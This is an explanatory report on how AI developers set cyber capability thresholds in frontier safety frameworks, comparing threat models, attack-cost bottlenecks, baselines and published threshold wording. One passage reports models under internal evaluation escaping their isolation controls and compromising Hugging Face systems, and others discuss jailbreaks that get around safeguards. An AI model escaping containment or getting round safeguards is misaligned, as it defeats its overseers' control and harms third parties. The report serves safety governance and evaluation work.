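# Capability thresholds for offensive cyber uplift in frontier AI evaluations

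## What a cyber capability threshold is

A cyber capability threshold is a stated level of skill at attacking computer systems. An AI developer commits to assess a model more closely, or to strengthen its safeguards, once the model reaches that level. Developers publish these thresholds in policies generally called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

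The policies deal mainly with severe harm. They cover a few routes to it, including cyberattack, help with biological or chemical weapons, and the automation of AI research. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation nonprofit METR, compared the policies of twelve companies and found capability thresholds in nine. Eleven of the twelve policies, all except that of the South Korean internet company Naver, include cyberattack in some form among their risks.

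### The if-then rule

AI companies don't know exactly what their next models will be able to do, so they write down in advance an ability that would worry them, a test for it, and the safeguards that follow if the test comes out positive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these rules "if-then commitments". Anthropic (2026), the first company to adopt them, says it did so because models were changing quickly. When it wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat interfaces, but they can now browse the web, run code and take many steps on their own.

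OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. The *Preparedness Framework* applies the Critical requirement whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Early safeguards matter in cyber because a model that can break into computers might do so from the developer's own test environment before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, in 2026, models under internal evaluation got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

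Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the testing that comes between the "if" and the "then". The company begins with a threat model, a written account of who might cause harm, by what route, and where an AI model would help. It uses this to define a "critical capability level", the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by that route. It then runs "early warning evaluations" before a new frontier model's first external release. It also sets an alert threshold below the critical level, to give warning before a model can reach that level unnoticed between full assessments. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. The response is usually to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft and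 to adopt deployment measures such as monitoring. But if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may just reset the alert.

Developers may therefore act on a threshold without confirming that a model has crossed it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic found its preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and in doubtful cases it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

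### From 2023 to the present

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. OpenAI followed within months. Google DeepMind became the third company with a framework in May 2024, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own frameworks, and four more joined later. Governments then began to make the voluntary practice a legal requirement. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that defines thresholds for catastrophic risk, and New York and the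 European Union have adopted related rules. Meanwhile, the companies kept revising their frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the table of thresholds in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no row for cyber. In April Google DeepMind added a lower tier of "tracked" levels, though none for cyber so far. In August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach than its current framework. Two weeks later, with *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

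### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three companies above, distinguishes four kinds of threshold in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026): compute, risk, capability and outcome.

A compute threshold uses the computing power used to train a model as a proxy for what the model can do. Training compute is easy to measure, but more of it does not always bring more risk. Risk can also rise without a large increase in compute, because a developer can make a model more capable after the main training is over. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning sometimes let it improve its models without a major new training run.

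A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood or severity of the harm itself. Harm is the outcome people care about, but it is hard to estimate. No test of a model can directly measure the probability of a catastrophe, so someone would have to estimate how many attackers will try, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do, using a model that nobody outside the company has used yet. As an indication of scale, California's law defines catastrophic risk by reference to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage.

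A capability threshold is defined by something the model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) defines it as a level of performance at which new or more scalable cyber hazards become feasible in the real world. Capability tracks risk better than compute does, and developers can measure it more easily than risk itself. The main weakness of these thresholds is that they depend on the choice of tests. A model may score well on tests that have little to do with what makes real attacks succeed, or badly on tests that miss what it is good at.

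An outcome threshold starts from a specific threat scenario, and the developer assesses how much the model would help bring it about. This ties the model directly to real-world harm. It also lets the developer sort models into medium, high and critical tiers according to how far they advance an attacker towards the outcome. But realistic scenarios are hard to write and test, and a list of them may leave out the attack that eventually happens.

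Capability thresholds became the usual choice as a compromise between closeness to harm and ease of measurement. Of the six companies whose cyber thresholds the Frontier Model Forum tabulates, five use capability thresholds and Meta uses outcomes. The two types can overlap, however. One of Meta's outcomes, the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, could also be described as a capability, and METR counts Meta among the nine companies with capability thresholds. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act also calls for developers to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

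The Forum sees some merit in a mixed approach, in which a developer would first use compute to flag models that deserve attention, then compare each with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable. A capability threshold on its own does not measure how many people want to attack or how well their targets can resist, so that information has to come from the threat model.

### The two scenarios

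The Frontier Model Forum says that most cyber thresholds are variations on two scenarios. It bases this on published frameworks and discussions among its member firms, so the claim reflects the industry's own view of where it agrees.

A model could enable people with little security training to mount sophisticated attacks. The help it gives them is called uplift, which is the increase in what an attacker can achieve with the model compared with a stated baseline without it, such as search engines and existing tools. A model can provide uplift through expert knowledge, troubleshooting or step-by-step instruction. Uplift matters most at bottlenecks, the steps in an attack that are slow, expensive or that few people can do. Help with steps any beginner can already manage makes little difference.

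In the other scenario, the model carries out an end-to-end attack, from first access to final objective, with no human directing it. The worry is scale and speed, because a human attacker has limited skill and time, whereas an autonomous system could work continuously against many targets at once and might overwhelm their defenders. A model can have one of these abilities without the other. It might tutor a novice very well but fail to navigate a real network, or it might be able to run a whole attack but need an expert to set it up.

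The thresholds also often refer to zero-days and hardened targets. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and nearly every company treats finding them as a sign of serious capability. A hardened target is a system protected to a good current standard, although the companies have not agreed on that standard. They also have not agreed on how much uplift is "significant" or "material", so each developer still has to use its own judgement.

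Frameworks focus on how much a model could help weak attackers and give much less attention to skilled, well-funded groups, including those that work for states. The Forum suggests that such groups may gain less from a model in the short run, but concedes they may be able to do the greatest harm.

### Dual use

Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the goal is to exploit it or repair it. This dual-use problem affects every cyber threshold, because a test can show that a model finds flaws, but not whether attackers or defenders will benefit. OpenAI argues that defenders currently have a "potentially temporary advantage" and should use it to find and fix weaknesses before strong offensive abilities spread. That advantage depends on speed, because a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched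 machine. Meta includes this timing in one of its thresholds, which concerns the exploitation of critical flaws "before defenders can find and patch them".

Some developers have been wary of setting a threshold because cyber capabilities are dual use. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold for it. Anthropic reasoned that stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because similar capabilities would also serve defence. A model that refuses every question about software flaws is of little use to the people who repair them, so Anthropic said it would consider tiered access, under which some users can do more than others. Thresholds also become outdated quickly because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, a capability that is advanced today may be ordinary defensive practice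 later.

### The tests and their vocabulary

Developers gather evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold through a capability assessment, which combines structured tests with expert analysis. The most common test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security exercise with a hidden string that proves success. These tasks are safe and easy to score, but the model is told exactly what to find, which a real attacker often doesn't know, and its training data may include published solutions.

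A cyber range is a simulated network on which evaluators can safely test multi-step attacks. It suits attacks in which the attacker uses access to one machine to reach others. Many ranges have no active defenders, so success on one does not show that a model could get past a security team watching for attacks.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that let evaluators compare models. They become less useful through contamination, when the answers leak into training data, and through saturation, when scores get so high that the benchmark can no longer separate one model from a better one. Some evaluators report a time horizon instead of a plain score, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. An agent is a model that acts through software tools. In this report, "persistence across sessions" means an agent's ability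 to carry on a task over long periods or separate runs. Security engineers use "persistence" differently, to mean an intruder's ability to keep access to a machine.

Other methods rely on people. In red-teaming, security experts probe a model by hand for abilities that a standard test would miss. In a controlled trial, also called an uplift study, one group attempts a security task with the model and another attempts it without, usually after random assignment. Controlled trials are the most direct way to measure uplift to human attackers, because the other methods mostly show what the model can do, and evaluators then have to infer how much a person would gain from it.

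All of these results depend on elicitation, which is evaluators' efforts to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, further training or more computation. A low score can result from poor elicitation as well as from a weak model. Anthropic (2026), in the running log of its policy, acknowledges that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Developers also use different elicitation methods, which makes their scores hard to compare. Google DeepMind adds that outsiders may work much harder to draw out a dangerous ability than the developer did when testing for it, and concludes that evaluations should err on the side of caution.

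## How a threshold is derived from a model of the threat

Developers derive a capability threshold by working backwards from an outcome they consider severe. They describe who might cause it and by what steps, and identify the steps that stop most attackers today. Then they ask which of those obstacles a model could remove. The ability to remove them becomes the threshold. Google DeepMind calls this the "minimal set" of capabilities in its definition of a critical level.

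### From a severe outcome to a capability

The harmful outcomes usually considered are attacks on critical infrastructure and data breaches that do great economic damage. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies can identify such outcomes by studying past disasters, surveying experts and holding workshops that bring AI researchers together with security specialists. An example of a past disaster is NotPetya, the destructive malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017.

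*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that starting from rare, extreme attacks can hide gradual changes in common ones. Phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to steal passwords or get into a network, might improve enough to shift the balance between attackers and defenders without coming near anyone's threshold. The paper proposes splitting each scenario into parts that developers can monitor separately, so that the scenario doesn't have to be right from the start.

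The developer next describes the attacker's skills, tools and resources, because the AI model only has to supply what the attacker lacks. Suppose a criminal group can already move through an ordinary company's network and extort its owner, but has nobody who can find new software flaws. The minimal set for this group contains one ability, finding and exploiting flaws. A beginner would need help with almost everything, so the minimal set would be much larger. A threshold that doesn't specify the attacker is therefore hard to test. Google DeepMind's level for chemical and biological weapons refers to "low to medium resourced actors", but its cyber level doesn't specify an actor.

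Developers mostly borrow their descriptions of the attack's stages from existing security practice. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven phases, beginning with reconnaissance (studying the target) and ending with "actions on objectives" (the theft or sabotage itself). MITRE ATT&CK is a larger public catalogue of attackers' goals and methods, based on real incidents.

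Developers then look for bottlenecks, because help with the hardest step can raise an attack's chance of success far more than help with an easy one. Suppose an attack has five steps that must all succeed, and the attacker has a 90% chance at each of four steps but only a 10% chance at the fifth. The attack succeeds about 6.6% of the time. A model that makes one of the easy steps certain raises this to 7.3%, while a model that raises the chance at the hard step to 50% brings it to 33%.

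A model below the threshold may already be dangerous if the developer has missed a route to the same harm that requires less capability. The Forum recommends regularly updating threat models with new incidents and test results, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

### Bottlenecks measured by cost

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), published by Google DeepMind, analyses bottlenecks in unusual detail. The researchers started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued across more than 20 countries. From these attempts and other incident databases, they selected seven representative types of attack, including phishing, malware, denial of service and zero-day attacks. They favoured types that were common, severe and likely to benefit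 from AI.

Rodriguez and colleagues make an economic argument. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, and costs like this have mostly limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. If a model does the work cheaply, more groups can afford such attacks. The researchers compare tracking this change to measuring inflation. Statisticians follow the price of a basket of goods, and evaluators could follow the cost of a basket of attacks as models improve.

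The researchers asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the cost of each phase of thirteen high-impact attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated the days of work and the direct expenses each phase would require if a Google security expert of median skill repeated the attack without AI tools. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any phase that accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

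| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance: studying the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponisation: preparing the malicious tools | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery: getting them to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation: using a flaw to break in | 4 | 10% |
| Installation: securing lasting access | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control: directing compromised machines | 3 | 6% |
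| Actions on objectives: the theft or sabotage itself | 5 | 18% |

Preparation was the expensive part of these attacks, but the sample is small enough for one case to change the result. The average cost of the final phase was $525,000, but it fell to $16,500 when the researchers left out SolarWinds, the 2020 espionage operation that reached its victims through a software supplier. The estimates also describe what the attacks would cost a Google employee, and a criminal group might struggle with different phases. A rule based on cost would also miss steps that are cheap to attempt but fail most of the time.

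Rodriguez and colleagues then matched 50 unpublished capture-the-flag tasks to the bottlenecks and tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025. It solved 11 of the 50, including one of the twelve hard ones. Its success rate was highest in operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), at 40%, and lowest in exploiting vulnerabilities, at about 6%. The researchers concluded that AI at that time mainly gave attackers more speed and scale.

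Those scores are now out of date, but the paper's criticism of evaluation practice doesn't depend on them. The researchers found that most evaluations concentrated on exploitation and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access to a compromised machine. In their survey, exploitation accounted for only about a tenth of the cost of an attack. A developer who tests only exploitation could therefore miss a large saving in the other stages.

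The method is meant to produce a "cost differential score" for each model. The researchers published a chart of where models might reduce costs, but they did not say how large a reduction would amount to severe harm. Some developers have given figures. *Toward Risk Thresholds* cites the AI company Magic, whose threshold includes a tenfold cut in what it costs a malicious expert to discover new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, and the Berkeley researchers could not establish why.

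### The choice of baseline

A tenfold reduction must be measured against a baseline. In a footnote, Google DeepMind defines the "additional" harm in its misuse levels as relative to a world without generative AI, so the threshold doesn't change when a competitor releases a stronger model. Google DeepMind considers other companies' models later, when it decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. If a public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, the company may conclude that its own release would add little risk. Its response to a model that crosses the threshold can therefore become less strict over time.

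Anthropic's 2026 draft scale rates jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, from 0 to 4. It uses a moving baseline, the tools attackers already have, which include public scanners and comparable AI models. The rating takes into account how far a jailbreak carries attackers beyond that baseline, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily attackers could discover it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond the baseline is rated 0, however easy it is to find or use.

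Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when it became public and no other tool could find it, the uplift would have been large. Finding the same flaw today would provide no uplift, because every scanner already detects it.

Comparing a model with existing AI makes sense for jailbreaks, since the company needs to know how much an attacker would gain from one now. It works less well for a threshold that has to hold over several generations of models. *Toward Risk Thresholds* warns that comparing each new model with earlier AI can gradually make an intolerable risk look normal. Suppose each of five successive models raises expected harm by 20% over the one before. No single increase looks alarming, but after the fifth, expected harm is about two and a half times what it was at the start.

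A fixed baseline has a different weakness. Attackers already use AI, so evidence about a world without it becomes harder to apply every year. And once every leading model has passed the threshold, it no longer distinguishes between them. Google DeepMind's approach at least separates whether a model is dangerous from how much its release would add to the existing danger.

Many thresholds don't specify a baseline for comparison. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, looked for a stated counterfactual in the cyber thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found one only in Google DeepMind's. OpenAI describes what a model can do but not what attackers could do without it. This makes its thresholds easier to test, but a model could reach one without adding much to real-world harm.

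### From words to a number

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary AI company, shows how a developer could turn a verbal threshold into a number. A model reaches the first cyber tier if it could carry out damaging attacks on its own, at a cost no higher than that of hiring human experts. The measurable threshold is solving, with 50% reliability, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A second tier, for multi-day campaigns across several systems, raises this to 40 hours.

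Hours of expert work are a convenient unit because people outside the field can understand them and evaluators can use them to compare models that took different tests. They also have some connection to the threat model, because attackers are short of skilled labour, among other things, and a model that can replace a day of it removes a real obstacle.

But the number covers time and reliability and omits the cost condition in METR's own verbal description of the tier. A model that solved the challenges at ten times the price of a human expert would meet the number without meeting the description. The number also doesn't distinguish tasks that take eight hours because they are difficult from those that take eight hours because they are tedious.

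At 50% reliability per task, an attacker's overall chance of success depends on the attack. If the attempts are independent and failure has no consequences, an attacker who tries four times has a 94% chance of at least one success. If a single failure alerts the defenders, the attacker may get only one try. And if the attack requires five such tasks in a row, with no retries, it succeeds about 3% of the time.

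The eight-hour tier also leaves out uplift to people. METR acknowledges that its tiers don't cover every scenario and suggests that developers may want other tiers for such uplift. It offers the tiers as illustrations and doesn't explain why it chose eight hours rather than four or sixteen.

### Quantitative risk models

Some researchers have tried to estimate the harm directly, which would give a threshold a firmer basis. An early attempt, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), asked experts how much a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty would help a cybercrime group develop and deploy malware. Seven of the twenty experts invited answered every question. The results suggested that the models of the time might raise the group's chance of success by 5–10%.

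A larger project at the research organisation SaferAI followed in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine attack scenarios. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method, and the basic equation is:

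*expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

As in the five-step example above, the probability of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each stage of the attack, given success at the stage before. The researchers first estimated all these quantities assuming AI gives attackers no real help, using incident data, case studies and expert review. They then re-estimated them for attackers with unrestricted access to a model that could solve particular tasks on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards.

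No data connect a score on Cybench with, for instance, the number of ransomware gangs, so this second step depends on judgement. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from each expert's range to produce a range for the total.

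The AI systems of autumn 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by low-skilled attackers. None of the four factors in the equation was the main cause across the scenarios, so AI seemed to affect both the number of attacks and their quality.

The count of seven out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The two exceptions are also doubtful. Expected harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder these attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which alone lowers an average that depends on rare, very costly attacks.

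The estimates are very uncertain. For the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times that of the simulated experts. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed more with one another about these quantities as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is a problem for setting thresholds, which usually concern abilities that models don't have yet.

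The threat models also assume that attackers can get around all of an AI model's safeguards and that defenders don't respond to the new threat. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but think comparisons between scenarios could help people decide what to work on first.

They built each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which new evidence about one changes the estimated probabilities of the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds* recommends the same tool as a remedy for yes-or-no thresholds, under which a model just below the line counts as safe and one just above it as dangerous. With a network, a developer could see the estimated risk rise as test results came in, but would still have to decide how much risk was too much.

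Anterola and colleagues carry the calculation through to a dollar limit. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, but most victims don't report. They then add their own assumptions about how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview (which Anthropic announced in April 2026) would help different attackers, and how much each form of release would expose it to misuse.

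Under the researchers' central assumptions, keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public. Public access would therefore add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. The added harm would exceed $1 billion even if the true cost of cybercrime were at the bottom of the range, but this result depends on the researchers' guesses about uplift, which they present as illustrative. They also take the $1 billion limit from California's law, where it applies to a single incident rather than a year's total.

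Perhaps for these reasons, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model reaches its lowest level if it can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, within a fixed computing budget, at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model did this before 2026, so they regard the first completions as a real change in capability. They prefer this rule to a minimum success rate such as 5% because a specific rate would be harder to defend.

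The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering it. However, with the type of interval chosen, any success puts the lower end above zero. One completion in ten attempts puts it at about 0.25%, which is enough to meet the requirement. Guarding against luck would require a minimum rate greater than zero, and someone would then have to defend that number.

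## What the published thresholds say

Most developers have not published a numerical threshold, so they have not had to defend one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon instead describe each cyber threshold in a sentence or two. The table compares these descriptions by whom the model helps and by how much, what it attacks, how much people still have to do, whether the attack has to be new, and how much harm follows. It uses the wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected in January 2026. A dash means that the company did not specify that point.

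| Threshold | Who is helped | How much | Target | People's part | Novelty | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | – | Removes bottlenecks to scaling | "Reasonably hardened" targets, or "operationally relevant" flaws | Automated | – | – |
| OpenAI Critical | – | Model does the work | "Many hardened" critical systems, or "hardened targets" | None, or only setting a goal | Zero-days, or novel strategies | – |
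| Google DeepMind Cyber uplift 1 | – | "Sufficient uplift" | – | – | – | "Severe scale" |
| Meta Cyber 1 | – | Model does the work | Well-protected corporate network | Automated | – | – |
| Meta Cyber 2 | – | Model does the work | Popular, well-secured software | Automated | Zero-days | – |
| Meta Cyber 3 | – | – | Individuals or companies | – | – | "Widespread economic damage" |
| Microsoft Medium | Low-skilled | Partly automates separate tasks | – | Carrying out the attack | – | Low-level |
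| Microsoft High | Low to medium skill | "Meaningful uplift" | Critical infrastructure, for example | – | Zero-days, for example | "Highly disruptive or destructive" |
| Microsoft Critical | Low-skilled, or expert and well-resourced | "Meaningful uplift", or "enables" | "Major vulnerabilities", or "hardened targets" | – | Novel strategies, for experts | – |
| Amazon | Moderately skilled | "Material uplift" beyond public tools | "High-value vulnerabilities" | Exploitation automated | New vulnerabilities | – |

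Some of this wording, including Meta's outcomes, may have changed since January. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, lists Meta and xAI among the companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Google DeepMind issued a new version of its framework in April 2026 but did not change the cyber level, and OpenAI's two levels date from April 2025.

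xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA also have policies, but these are harder to fit into such a table. METR describes xAI's as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks and NVIDIA's as built around the risks of particular domains. A benchmark score gives outsiders something to check, though it doesn't identify an attacker, a target or a harm.

Microsoft and Amazon describe a person who becomes more capable with the model's help, so they specify the attacker and say less about autonomy. OpenAI and Meta mostly describe work that the model does itself, so they specify the target and leave out the attacker. Google DeepMind specifies only the consequence. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's without either company having made a mistake. Suppose a model can break into a well-protected corporate network on its own, but only an expert can set it up. It would reach Meta's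 Cyber 1 but might not help the moderately skilled attacker in Amazon's threshold.

### Who is helped, and how much

Amazon gives the clearest description of an attacker. Its example is someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive security, which is specific enough for an evaluator to recruit such people for a trial. Amazon also states a baseline, "other publicly available research or tools", so its threshold rises as public tools improve. It is unclear whether "tools" includes other companies' AI models. If it does, a model that would have crossed the threshold two years ago might not cross it today.

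Microsoft defines four levels. At Low, the model can answer questions about threats but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack. At Medium, it helps a low-skilled person with parts of basic phishing or spoofing. The boundary between the top two levels, High and Critical, is less clear. At High, the model gives meaningful uplift to someone of low to medium skill in a highly disruptive attack, and Microsoft's examples include finding new zero-day exploit chains (several unknown flaws used together). At Critical, it gives a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting "major vulnerabilities". A model that helps a beginner find a chain of zero-days seems to meet both descriptions.

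A model can also reach Microsoft's Critical level by enabling a "well-resourced and expert actor" to carry out novel strategies against hardened targets. This is the only entry in the table that refers to expert attackers, the group the Forum says most frameworks neglect. However, "enables" leaves open whether the expert could have done the same without the model.

OpenAI doesn't identify an attacker in its *Preparedness Framework*, but it does in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European law. The second document has three cyber tiers. At Tier 1, the model offers no more than public resources do, or gives technical help with known methods of attack. Tier 2 repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s High level and adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations". Tier 3 repeats the Critical level almost word for word.

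The examples in Tier 2 go beyond the wording of the High level. They include finding and exploiting flaws in technically novel ways, running stealthy long campaigns or aggressive short ones, and performing consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a model must do all of these. If it must, Tier 2 is a higher bar than High, although the two descriptions otherwise match.

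OpenAI's cyber levels have no stated baseline, but OpenAI applies one earlier, when it decides which kinds of risk to track. One of its criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. OpenAI repeats the comparison with 2021 in its High level for biological weapons but not in its cyber levels.

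The thresholds describe the amount of help in words that are open to interpretation. Suppose a model cuts the cost of a serious attack to a fifth. That is more than the doubling of productivity in OpenAI's 2023 draft, but less than the tenfold reduction Google DeepMind used to require. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether it is "meaningful", "material" or "sufficient" without either misreading the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that this subjectivity may make it hard to set safety benchmarks that are comparable across companies.

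### What the model attacks, and how much it does alone

The word "hardened" can be tested in a similar way. A mid-sized company might install patches promptly and require multi-factor authentication (MFA, a second proof of identity besides a password), but have nobody watching its network at night. Meta's example of a best-practice environment is "Fully patched, MFA-protected", so a model that compromised this company automatically would probably reach Cyber 1. The company is probably also "reasonably hardened", the standard in OpenAI's High level, but it's much less clear that it is "hardened", as the Critical level requires.

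The difference has large consequences for OpenAI. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs safeguards before release. For a Critical model, the guideline is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The word "reasonably" is not the only difference between the levels, since Critical also involves novelty and less human direction, but OpenAI does not define "hardened" or "reasonably hardened".

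Other words in the Critical level raise smaller problems. One way for a model to reach the level is to develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems. Read literally, "of all severity levels" would exclude a model that found only the most dangerous flaws. That can't be the intention, so the phrase presumably means "up to and including the most severe". "Many" has no obvious reading. It would be unclear whether a model that broke three out of three critical systems had met the threshold, and it might also be unclear for one that broke ten out of a hundred.

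Both of OpenAI's levels list alternatives joined by "OR". A model can reach High by automating whole attacks against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. The second route doesn't require the model to move through a network. OpenAI also introduces the two routes with "including by", so a model that removed some other bottleneck could qualify too. A poor result on a simulated network therefore can't rule out High without evidence about the other routes.

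The thresholds also differ in how much they leave for people to do. At Microsoft's Medium level, the model helps with planning but not execution. In Amazon's threshold, a person uses the model to automate exploitation. Meta describes its first two outcomes only as "automated". OpenAI's Critical level sets a different standard for each of its two routes. The model must either develop exploits "without human intervention" or carry out whole attacks given "only a high level desired goal". The second standard is stricter about what evaluators may provide at the start. If they gave the model a map of the network or told it which machine was vulnerable, and then left it alone, nobody would intervene during the attack, but the model would have started with more than a goal.

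Most of the higher levels involve novelty, but in different senses. A zero-day is an unknown flaw, but it may be of a kind that experts have seen hundreds of times. OpenAI's phrase "novel strategies" suggests something rarer. OpenAI says novel operations are the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce", but its examples are new zero-days and new ways of controlling compromised machines. By that explanation, an otherwise routine intrusion might count as novel if the model found one new flaw. Meta's Cyber 1 doesn't require novelty, so a model could reach it using only techniques that defenders already know, if those techniques worked against a well-protected network.

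### How much harm is enough

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition is in a footnote, not in the cyber levels themselves. For comparison, the previous section's estimate of the cost of global cybercrime was about $500 billion for one year.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a much lower figure. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The financial figures differ by a factor of at least 100, but the two documents describe the most dangerous cyber capability in almost the same words. OpenAI acknowledges that the documents may use different definitions of catastrophic risk, and they don't contradict each other, since a model that can cause the larger harm can also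 cause the smaller one. But if OpenAI had worked backwards from the harm to the minimum capability needed, as the method in the previous section prescribes, the lower figure should have produced a lower capability threshold. It looks more as though the company wrote the capability levels first and added the legal definition later.

Google DeepMind's threshold depends almost entirely on harm. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". "Sufficient" adds little, because the uplift is sufficient when the harm is severe. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe". Its glossary includes a lower grade of harm, "significant but not severe", but doesn't define the boundary between the two.

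"Expected harm" normally means the damage multiplied by its probability. If a model raises the chance of an attack that would do $100 billion in damage by one percentage point, it adds $1 billion in expected harm. The threshold could refer to either amount, and neither would clearly be severe under OpenAI's definition.

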